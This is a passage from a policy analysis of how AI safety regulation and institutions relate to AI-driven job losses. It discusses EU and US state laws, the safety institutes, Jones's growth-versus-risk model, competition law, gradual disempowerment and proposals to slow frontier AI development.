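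Developers can use a code of practice to comply with these duties. In artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter call it a "voluntary tool". The 2025 *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI) requires every signatory to consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also list other possible risks, and the code's examples include risks to "economic security" and risks from the concentration of power.

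The code's glossary does not define economic security. The term could mean workers' incomes or a country's supply of energy and chips. The code lists the number of businesses using a model as a possible source of risk, which supports the incomes reading. Under that reading, a signatory would at least have to consider the million jobs. If it then decided that mass job losses were a systemic risk, it would have to analyse them and decide whether they were acceptable, using criteria it had written itself.

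| Law or code | Does it require a single incident? | Harm it covers | Duty arising from the million jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No | Harm to health, safety, security, rights or society as a whole | Arguably, to assess and reduce the risk |
| EU code of practice | No | Four specified risks, and others that signatories identify | Probably, to consider the risk |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property | None |
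| New York's RAISE Act | Yes | The same as California | None |

The AI Act also has rules for high-risk uses of AI, including employment decisions. They would cover an employer that used AI to choose which staff to dismiss, but not one that dismissed staff because AI could do their work. The rules will not apply until 2 December 2027, as Liu notes, because the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them.

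### Should the definition of risk include jobs?

*The Human Utility Factor* (Kandasamy, 2026) surveyed 32 AI laws, standards and company policies and found that none sets an enforceable limit on job losses or other damage to the economy as a whole. Kandasamy attributes this to all of them being designed to assess whether a particular system behaves safely, not the combined effect of many such systems on a labour market.

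The proposed remedy is a single welfare score, calculated from how much work firms automate, how much income the government redistributes and how many people have jobs. Each country would have limits based on the score, and the EU could add these limits to the AI Act. But when Kandasamy let simulated agents learn to maximise the score, they scored well with a lot of automation and little redistribution, which defeated the score's purpose. Kandasamy concludes that governments would have to enforce a minimum level of redistribution separately.

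A simpler objection to putting such limits into safety law is that a developer cannot control a country's unemployment rate or its welfare spending, though it can make its model refuse to help with a biological weapon. If California simply added job losses to its definition of catastrophic risk, each developer would have to write its own plan for managing unemployment, and nobody elected the developers to decide how much unemployment is tolerable.

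A duty to disclose would suit safety law better. SB 53 already requires a public report on each new frontier model, and the legislature could require that report to cover which kinds of office work the model can do and how well. This would have given the public some of what the developer's economists knew, without making the developer responsible for employers' decisions.

New York has the easier route to such a change. From 2028, its new AI office must publish a yearly report that includes any updates it recommends to the RAISE Act. California's technology department will recommend updates to SB 53 each year, but only to the definitions of a frontier model and of the developers the law covers, not to the definition of catastrophic risk.

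### The safety institutes' narrower remits

In February 2025, days after the Paris summit made the future of work a priority, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The institute would concentrate on risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. In June the US Commerce Department renamed its own institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to focus on demonstrable risks such as hacking and biological weapons.

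Neither institute had focused mainly on jobs, so the new names took little economic work away from them. But the names made it less likely that either would expand into economics at a time when summits and scientific reports were expanding to cover it. Britain's institute has still helped the government's Future of Work Unit, which suggests that a narrow remit does not prevent cooperation.

The United States had earlier tried to cover both AI safety and disruption to work in one document, President Biden's 2023 executive order, which AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023) summarises. The Commerce Department worked on testing, while the president's economic advisers and the Labor Department reported on jobs. The order did not create a joint agency. President Trump rescinded the whole order on his first day back in office, in January 2025,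 so both parts lost their legal basis at the same time.

### Why the Treasury has a leading part in the June 2026 order

The Treasury comes first in the list of departments that must carry out the main section of Trump's June 2026 order on frontier models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies it as the lead agency for both the voluntary scheme through which developers show the government their models and the clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. The Treasury probably has this role because banks are an obvious target for hackers and it already coordinates their cyber defence. The order is therefore probably not a step towards joint institutions for safety and economic harm, even though the Treasury is also responsible for tax policy.

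The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the scheme covers, and the text in the Federal Register makes hacking ability the only criterion. A model that could replace a million office workers but was poor at hacking would not be covered. Frontier models tend to be good at both office work and hacking, so the Treasury will probably get early access to many of the models that matter for jobs. But the tests are classified, and the agreements with developers will limit how officials can use what they learn. The order also doesn't require the Treasury's cybersecurity staff to share information with its tax economists.

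The order also gives only a marginal role to CAISI, the institute with the most experience of testing models for the government. Its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is only consulted, through the commerce secretary. An earlier draft left the secretary out of the consultations, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm. That draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model, which the signed version cut to 30. In August, Tanner and colleagues could not tell whether the new scheme would connect with CAISI's testing agreements or run alongside them.

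The Congressional Research Service found that the Treasury had not specifically asked for money in the 2027 budget to run the clearinghouse. The administration has not settled how its safety bodies fit together or how to pay for them, so it is poorly placed to ask them to deal with unemployment too.

### The case for one institution

The best reason for a joint institution is that safety policy and economic policy both depend on how fast AI is advancing. Suppose a safety institute expects AI to do most office work within three years, while the finance ministry assumes in its budget that this will take 15. The government might then give itself emergency powers over AI models while planning to reform payroll taxes gradually. At least one of those policies would be based on a bad forecast, and with separate institutions it may be nobody's job to notice that the forecasts conflict.

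Much of the technical evidence is relevant to both safety and economic harm. For example, if a model can work for a full day without help, that affects both the risk of automated hacking and the risk that bookkeepers lose their jobs. A joint institution could test the model once, and the developer would negotiate access and confidentiality with one body instead of two.

Liu adds a reason from the robotics industry, where a few companies control the general AI models that robots run on, while the effects on jobs and safety appear at the many sites that use the robots. The same is true of AI in offices. A safety institute knows the developers and a labour ministry knows the workplaces, so a body that dealt with both groups could more easily connect a new model with what happened after employers adopted it.

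### The case for separate institutions

Testing AI systems for safety and measuring their economic effects require different expertise. Someone who can break into a simulated company network is unlikely to know how to separate AI's effect on hiring from the effect of interest rates. A joint institution could employ both kinds of specialist, as central banks employ both economists and bank examiners.

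A joint institution would find it harder to give both safety and economic harm steady attention. Ministers would want to hear about jobs every month, when the unemployment figures came out, but a test showing that an AI model gives no help with biological weapons would rarely make the news. If the budget were tight and voters were complaining about jobs, the director would be tempted to move staff there from work on rare disasters. After a serious cyberattack, staff could be moved from economic work to safety.

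The political argument for separation is stronger. Almost nobody defends helping terrorists make weapons, but people disagree about how much to tax companies and how much to pay those without work. If the same officials tested models and argued for redistribution, opponents of redistribution would have a reason to distrust the tests. The end of Biden's order, which covered both subjects, illustrates the risk of combining them. But it is weak evidence that the economic part caused the problem, because Trump also objected to the order's safety rules. CAISI survived the change of president with a new name and a narrower remit.

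A joint institution might also lose the voluntary cooperation of developers, which American safety testing largely depends on. In September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House accord that calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight. President Trump called the accord "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as formalising self-regulation. A company might be less willing to open its models to a body that was also gathering evidence for Casar's tax on AI.

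That last objection would mostly disappear if Congress made testing compulsory, which the Congressional Research Service lists as an option. The political objection would remain, but it applies much more to decisions than to evidence. The UN's scientific panel covers both safety and economic harm in one report, and its co-chairs could do that partly because they declined to recommend any policies.

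### Separate agencies with a shared channel

Financial regulators faced a similar problem before the 2008 crisis. Each agency supervised its own banks, insurers or markets, and none was responsible for dangers that built up across all of them. In 2010 Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, chaired by the treasury secretary. The heads of the main regulators sit on the council and share information, but each agency keeps its own staff, legal powers and duties. A research office collects data for the council.

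An AI council could bring together the safety institute, the labour ministry, the statistics office and the finance ministry. In the example of the million jobs, it might work like this:

1. In January, the safety institute tests the unreleased model and finds that it can complete 80% of a standard set of customer-service tasks, compared with 50% for the previous model.
2. The institute gives the council that result, but not the model's technical details.
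3. The statistics office adds questions for call centres to its next survey, and the labour ministry checks that its payment systems could handle more claims.
4. The developer releases the model in March. When the survey finds falling employment, the labour ministry decides whether to extend benefits, using its own legal powers.

Officials would use the test result only to decide where to look, and it would not by itself trigger any payment or tax. This approach is less ambitious than a joint institution, but it would give the government a few months' head start.

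The council would need strict rules on how its members could use the information. To keep developers cooperating, the law could bar the finance ministry from using test results to calculate a particular company's tax. Early news of the model would also be valuable to investors, since it might cause shares in call-centre companies to fall sharply. Officials would therefore need trading restrictions like those that already apply to staff at financial regulators.

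The American financial council found it easier to share information than to use it against powerful companies. It can place large financial companies other than banks under stricter supervision, and it did this to four of them. By 2018 none was still supervised this way, because one had won in court and the council had released the others. Financial regulators also started with legal powers to demand data. Most AI safety institutes lack these powers, and a council whose members all depended on voluntary disclosure would have little to share.

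A council could also become a place where officials exchange reports and do nothing. Liu proposes a useful test, under which a government has responded only when it changes an enforceable duty, opens a formal review, or delivers money or other help. Statements and preliminary consultations do not count. The European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks across the EU's financial system, requires authorities that receive its recommendations to act on them or explain why they have not. An AI council could have the same rule, so a labour ministry that ignored a warning about call centres would have to explain why.

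California can already pass reports of AI safety incidents to other state agencies. New York can do the same, and can also share summaries of developers' risk assessments. New York's AI office is part of the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers, and large developers pay its costs. But these powers cover only documents about catastrophic risk, which would not include a prediction that a model would replace a million workers.

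## Where do the two agendas conflict, and where do they support each other?

Some decisions will serve one agenda at the expense of the other, however governments divide the work between agencies. Delaying a powerful model might prevent a disaster, but it would also delay the growth that could pay for health care and unemployment benefits. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) uses a short mathematical model to calculate how much risk of human extinction would be worth accepting for such growth.

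### How much risk is growth worth?

Jones, an economist at Stanford, imagines that society can choose how many years, *T*, to use advanced AI. Each year of use raises consumption per person at a rate *g*, but also carries a risk *d* of killing everyone. If consumption *c* starts at 1, then:

*c* = exp(*gT*)

Chance of survival = exp(−*dT*)

Society wants the highest expected welfare, which is the chance of survival multiplied by *u*(*c*), the utility people get from their consumption. Using AI for slightly longer brings a gain of *g* × *c* × *u*′(*c*), where *u*′(*c*) is the utility of one more dollar. It also brings an expected loss of *d* × *u*(*c*), because people who die lose everything. Society should stop when the gain and the loss are equal:

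*g* × *c* × *u*′(*c*) = *d* × *u*(*c*)

Dividing both sides by *d* × *c* × *u*′(*c*) gives:

*u*(*c*) / [*c* × *u*′(*c*)] = *g* / *d*

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for the average American, since economists commonly value a year of life at around $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000. If AI brings 10% annual growth and a 1% annual risk of extinction, the right side is 10. Using AI then stays worthwhile until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

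As people get richer, an extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more. How quickly this happens depends on a number economists call relative risk aversion. If it is 1, utility is logarithmic, so each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. The value of a year of life is then 6 + log *c*, which reaches 10 when consumption is 55 times higher. Consumption takes 40 years to grow that much, and the chance of surviving those years is exp(−0.4), or 67%.

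If relative risk aversion is 2, utility is 7 − 1/*c*, where *c* is consumption relative to its starting level, so utility can never exceed 7 however rich people become. The value of a year of life is 7*c* − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption has risen by only 57%. Society should therefore stop after four and a half years.

| Relative risk aversion | Yearly extinction risk | Years of use | Final consumption | Chance of survival |
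|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 40 | 55 times today's | 67% |
| 2 | 1% | 4.5 | 1.6 times | 96% |
| 3 | 1% | 2.4 | 1.3 times | 98% |
| 1, 2 or 3 | 2% | 0 | No change | 100% |

At a yearly risk of 2%, *g*/*d* is only 5, which is already below the present value of a year of life, so society should not use the AI at all. Jones says that his two risk figures are "completely made up", so the model can't be used to decide whether to stop. It does show that the decision depends heavily on a difference of one percentage point in risk, which nobody can measure.

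In a second version, society faces the whole risk at once. With relative risk aversion of 2, it should accept a risk of up to 4.9% in exchange for 10% growth, and only 7.1% even for infinite consumption. But if AI also halved the yearly death rate, from 1% to 0.5%, the acceptable risk for 10% growth would rise to 29%. Medical gains justify much more risk than wealth does because longer lives do not lose their value the way extra consumption does.

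Jones leaves out safety research, which could lower the risk, but acknowledges that it may be best to delay using AI until that research has done so. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, objects to treating the danger as fixed, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that people sometimes talk as if building AI were like rolling "grim cosmic dice", when the odds depend on how developers build it. If safety work cut the yearly risk in Jones's formula to 0.1%, a society with relative risk aversion of 2 would use AI for 27 years instead of four and a half. Consumption would rise 14-fold, and the chance of survival would be slightly higher, at 97%. Safety research that worked this well would remove much of the conflict between growth and safety. *The AI Dilemma*, Tom Houlden's extension of the model, allows society to pause first, and its corrected results include cases in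 which a pause is the best choice.

Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think extinction is worse because it also prevents all future generations, which would be a reason for more caution.

For economic policy, the most important simplification is that everyone shares equally in the growth. Jones notes that poorer people would accept more risk, because extra income is worth more to them. With relative risk aversion of 2, someone who consumes half the average would want to use AI for about 11 years, but only if her own consumption grows by 10% a year. If most of the gains go to the owners of capital and her consumption grows by 2%, *g*/*d* is 2, and she should not accept a 1% yearly risk at all. Someone with average consumption would need growth of more than 6% to accept that risk. Sharing the gains more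 widely therefore makes a given risk easier to justify to the people who bear it.

### When the government needs the money

A government that gets much of its income from AI companies might be reluctant to restrict them. In the American oil industry, for example, the Minerals Management Service both collected royalties from offshore drilling and regulated its safety. After the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in 2010, killing 11 workers, a presidential commission concluded that the agency had put revenue ahead of safety, and the government split it up.

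Public ownership can have a similar effect. The political scientists David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro found that public organisations broke American laws on clean air and drinking water more often than private ones, and were less likely to face penalties. Governments can also come to protect companies they have sued. In 2003 an Illinois judge ordered the tobacco company Philip Morris to post a $12 billion bond before it could appeal against a verdict. Dozens of states supported a smaller bond because they relied on yearly payments from the company under an earlier settlement.

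The conflict grows with the public's financial stake in AI. If a safety rule cut the value of AI companies by a tenth, Senator Sanders's proposed $7 trillion fund would lose $700 billion. If it cut AI sales by a tenth, Representative Casar's tax would raise about a tenth less. Sanders's fund would also have the votes to stop a dangerous project, but its commissioners would be voting against the fund's own income, and the record of other publicly owned organisations is not encouraging.

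In August 2025 the chip companies Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the American government 15% of their revenue from certain AI chips sold in China, in return for export licences. The government had earlier restricted those chips on national security grounds. The deal gave it a financial reason to want more sales of a product it had considered dangerous, though this does not prove that the money was why it allowed the sales.

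Norway depends far more on oil than the United States would on Sanders's fund, yet it regulates drilling strictly. In 2004 it moved safety regulation out of the agency that manages its oil resources. A country with an AI fund could keep its safety institute separate from the officials who run the fund, although elected politicians would still be in charge of both.

### Market power and competition law

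Anthropic's support for regulation has brought accusations of "regulatory capture", or shaping regulation to suit itself, as Amodei (2026) acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. A rule that costs every developer $5 million a year takes 0.05% of revenue from a company with $10 billion in sales, but 5% from one with $100 million. If small companies leave the market, the remaining ones can charge more, and fewer owners share the gains from AI.

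Europe's privacy law, the GDPR, made the market for website technology more concentrated. Garrett Johnson and colleagues followed more than 27,000 websites and found that they used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers in the week after enforcement began in 2018. The websites tended to keep the largest suppliers, so market concentration rose by 17%. The overall effect had faded by the end of the year, but it lasted in advertising.

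Present AI safety laws in the United States mostly avoid entrenching the leading companies by exempting smaller developers. Amodei's latest proposals go much further than these laws. In *AI: Pacing 2.0*, an investor's newsletter, Parekh (2026) describes part of them as "something close to a license to train", because an agency could stop a company from training a model. Such a system could protect companies that already know how to satisfy the agency. But limits on the most capable models would mainly slow the companies in front, including Anthropic, and give rivals time to catch up. Compulsory testing is therefore more likely to entrench the leaders than these limits are.

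Competition law could also hinder safety agreements between developers. If the three leading developers privately agreed to wait 90 days before using each new model to build the next, a court might treat this as an illegal agreement between competitors to restrict what they produce. In a 1978 case, a society of American engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the defence and left it to Congress to decide whether competition was harmful.

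Competition law is worth keeping. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete over cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. AI companies that agreed on how much testing was enough could hold back safety in the same way.

It is hard to tell how much competition law has obstructed AI safety work, since a company that drops an idea on its lawyers' advice will rarely announce it. Some kinds of cooperation carry little legal risk. For example, American competition authorities said in 2014 that companies could generally share information about cyber threats. A joint slowdown is more legally doubtful, unless a law requires it. On the day Amodei published his November proposals, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on the capability of superintelligent AI. Parekh points out that they named no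 role for government. Competitors that agreed on such limits by themselves would be in a weaker legal position than companies that obeyed a statute.

### Do jobs distract politicians from catastrophe?

Job losses are easier to imagine than a loss of control over AI, and they affect more voters in an ordinary year. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei says the economy and lasting job loss have arguably attracted more public attention than his other subjects, which include public safety. If politicians can deal with only one AI problem at a time, they may choose jobs over safety.

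Research on public opinion gives some reason to doubt that concern about jobs distracts people from catastrophic risks. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, and found that reading about existential risks from AI did not make participants less worried about its immediate harms. This suggests that people can worry about more than one danger from AI, but the experiments didn't test whether reading about jobs makes people less worried about catastrophe.

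For Sanders and Casar, at least, concern about workers did not displace concern about catastrophe. They had already introduced their bills on sharing AI wealth and funding public jobs when, in September 2026, they called for a ban on superintelligence after a series of AI-powered cyberattacks. Dahlkamp and Brugger (2026) report in *Bernie Sanders, Greg Casar call for ban on artificial superintelligence* that Casar wants Democrats to stand with people who fear AI will make them "poorer, less safe and less free".

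Congress could help or hurt either agenda by combining the two in one bill. Democrats won both houses in the November elections, and Parekh reports that Senate Democrats are preparing comprehensive AI legislation for 2027, which would still need the president's signature. A single bill could attract votes for safety testing from members who mainly want help for workers, but negotiators could also drop the testing to save the unemployment benefits, or the other way round.

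Ignoring AI's effect on jobs could also lead to ineffective safety policy. Amodei sees hostility to data centres largely as "a symbol or outlet for broader economic anxieties". Blocking a data centre doesn't protect a town's call-centre workers, because their employer can use AI that runs elsewhere, and it doesn't make that AI safer.

### Slower automation and slower AI

Safety researchers want time to understand new models, and workers want time to find other jobs, so both might seem to benefit if everything moved more slowly. *Optimal Gradualism* (Lehr and Restrepo, 2024) supports part of this idea. It models an economy in which machines can do the work of certain occupations and keep getting cheaper. People who remain in those occupations can charge only what a machine would cost. They can move to better work, but finding it or learning the skills takes years.

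Lehr and Restrepo apply the model to Americans who had routine jobs in 1985. By 2007, these workers' wages had fallen 16% relative to those of similar workers in other occupations. The researchers estimate that only 2.7% of them moved to an unaffected occupation each year, so about three-quarters would still be in their old one after a decade. They calculate that the best policy would have been to tax automation technology at 7.5% to 10% from 1985 to 1995 and then phase out the tax. This would have turned the affected workers' welfare loss of 1% to 3% into a gain of up to 1%.

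In the model, a tax on automation is still worthwhile even if the government also improves unemployment benefits, because benefits cannot be aimed precisely at the occupations that machines have disrupted. Beraja and Zorzi (2023) also favour taxing automation, and calculate that the best speed of automation is considerably lower than the one firms choose.

However, Lehr and Restrepo estimate no gain from slowing technological progress itself. Suppose a new machine would do a job for $80, while an existing one does it for $88. A 10% tax on the new machine or a delay in its invention would keep the price at $88 and protect workers' pay equally well. But the tax would raise $8 that the government could give back to households, while the delay would make employers spend that $8 on running a less efficient machine.

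A tax on automation slows the adoption of AI, whereas many safety researchers want to slow the development of more capable models. This difference weakens the supposed alliance between the two agendas. Slower adoption would not prevent a developer from losing control of a model that no employer has bought, and employers can still replace staff with models that have passed every safety test.

The figures may also be a poor guide to AI. If AI can do a $45,000 customer-service job for $4,500, a 10% tax raises its cost to only $4,950, and nobody could live on the wage needed to compete with that. The model also assumes that workers can move to unaffected occupations and that everyone is better off in the end. If machines could eventually do all work, a gradual transition would give people more time but not better jobs.

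### When the economy no longer needs people

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that humanity could lose control of its future by losing its economic importance, even if no AI escapes or attacks anyone. Governments and companies have served people partly because they needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Using AI instead may be sensible for each organisation, and one that refuses may lose to its rivals. But people gradually lose the leverage that came from being needed. A strike has little effect if machines do the work, and a government that lives on taxes from AI companies has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them.

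Economic and political losses would then reinforce each other. The owners of AI could use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, and the new laws could make them wealthier. Most people might no longer be able to reverse this process by the time they wanted to.

Economic history offers some support. Korinek writes that before the Industrial Revolution, land was scarce and "the marginal human was dispensable". Workers then became scarce and their pay rose. Many countries also gave ordinary people the vote during the industrial period, though wars, ideas and political movements also contributed to that.

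Roger Myerson, a Nobel laureate in economics, makes a related argument about the middle class in *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He divides workers into "caretakers", who must be physically present, and "networkers", who could work from home during the pandemic. Networkers receive information, apply their knowledge to it and send instructions or advice to others, the kind of work that AI can learn from examples.

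Earlier machines replaced physical labour, but the telegraph and its successors made human judgement more useful by carrying information further. Large organisations needed many educated people, and Myerson thinks the growth of this literate middle class may have helped democracy spread. AI could reverse the trend by making administration cheaper, so that larger organisations need fewer people to run them. Wealth and power would then become concentrated in the same small group.

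Neither argument is easy to test. Pensioners do little paid work but have great political influence, which suggests that votes can protect people whom employers no longer need. However, pensioners live in countries that rely on other people's work. Oil states are a closer comparison because their governments can fund themselves with oil revenue instead of taxing wages. The political scientist Michael Ross found that oil wealth helps authoritarian governments survive, but Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over a longer period and did not find that oil made them less democratic. Norway was a stable democracy before it discovered oil and has remained one.

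If Kulveit and colleagues are right, the design of economic policy matters for safety as well as for living standards. A basic income would feed people, but they would depend on a government that might no longer need anything from them. Legal rights to a dividend, or votes over how companies use AI, would leave people with more influence. Myerson suggests a tax on AI to pay for education, because people will study less if employers no longer reward human intelligence. The education would also help safety, since checking the work of AI systems requires people who understand it. He also wants stronger local political institutions to balance the concentration of power.

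### Three proposals to slow AI down

Most proposals for "pacing" in 2026 concern development. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when AI above a specified capability level gets built in a given jurisdiction. It notes that there are many possible reasons to do this but concentrates on existential risk.

| | July employee letter | Amodei's November plan | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
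|---|---|---|---|
| What would slow down | Nothing yet, but governments would develop the means to slow automated AI research | The use of new models to build better ones, and models too capable for their safeguards | All advanced AI development |
| For how long | Not stated | 60 to 90 days for each new model | Until a new agency has rules, and permanently for superintelligence |
| Who would act | The US government, with other countries | Congress and a qualified agency | A new cabinet-level department |
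| Measures for workers | None | None among the five principles | None in the sponsors' summary |

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) is a letter signed by 1,171 people from frontier AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They fear that automated research could make AI improve faster than people can understand or control it, and say competition prevents any company or country from slowing down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing AI development. The letter itself would not prevent or delay any job losses, but the tools could later help workers, because a method for checking that a rival has slowed down would work whatever the reason for slowing.

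Amodei's plan is more detailed. His five principles are risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators inside AI companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and pacing frontier development. In September he included "serious economic disruption" among AI's risks, but the legislation he outlined in November is about safety. In June he had proposed limiting the government's power to block models to four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that makes the other three worse. Under that proposal, the government could not block a model that was safe in these respects, even if it could replace a million office workers. Amodei would slow job losses separately, with wage insurance and tax incentives for employers that keep their staff.

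The speed limit would give workers little extra time. Suppose AI that can do most office work is six generations of models away, and each generation takes six months to develop. A 90-day wait after each would add at most 18 months to the three years. The delay would be shorter in practice because researchers could keep working with older models. At the rate Lehr and Restrepo found for routine jobs, only about 4% of affected workers would move to a new occupation in an extra 18 months. Governments might make better use of the time, for example by fixing their unemployment benefit systems. The wait applies only to using a model to build other models, so a company could still sell the new model to employers in the meantime.

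Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days, which would add 12 weeks over six generations. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself* (2026) sees the gap between this and the recommended 60 to 90 days as a sign of investor pressure. Anthropic has also postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, and used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems. The delay therefore clearly benefited safety, but brought no comparable benefit for employment. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) says Amodei's proposals have had "a chilly reception outside Anthropic".

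Sanders and Casar's ban, set out in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would do most to protect jobs in the severe scenarios. It would cover AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, which is close to the point at which Korinek expects workers to lose their special place in the economy. Violators could face 20 years in prison. Several employees of AI companies support the bill, but Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence and create Department of AI*, considered it unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

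The definition may be too broad to work well. Today's best models already match or exceed people at many cognitive tasks, so a court might have to decide whether some products on sale are illegal. If it ruled them legal, employers could keep using them to automate work for years, so a pause in development would not help customer-service employees whose jobs existing models can do.

Amodei opposes a pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. That could also hurt American workers. If employers bought more capable AI from abroad, people would still lose their jobs, and more of the profits would go to companies that are harder for Congress to tax. Sanders and Casar would seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent this, but their domestic pause would not depend on other countries agreeing.

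Slowing AI may also delay treatments that would save lives. Jones's model gives equal weight to a death from disease and a death from an AI catastrophe. If AI could halve a yearly death rate of 1%, each year without it would raise a person's chance of dying by 0.5 percentage points, which amounts to 41 million deaths in a world of 8.2 billion people. A year's delay is then worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about half a percentage point. Someone who also counts future generations would accept a much smaller reduction. The number of lives lost to a delay also depends on how quickly new medicines reach patients. Amodei writes that drugs typically take seven or eight years to pass through the American and European approval systems, so faster trials could make up for several months of slower AI development.
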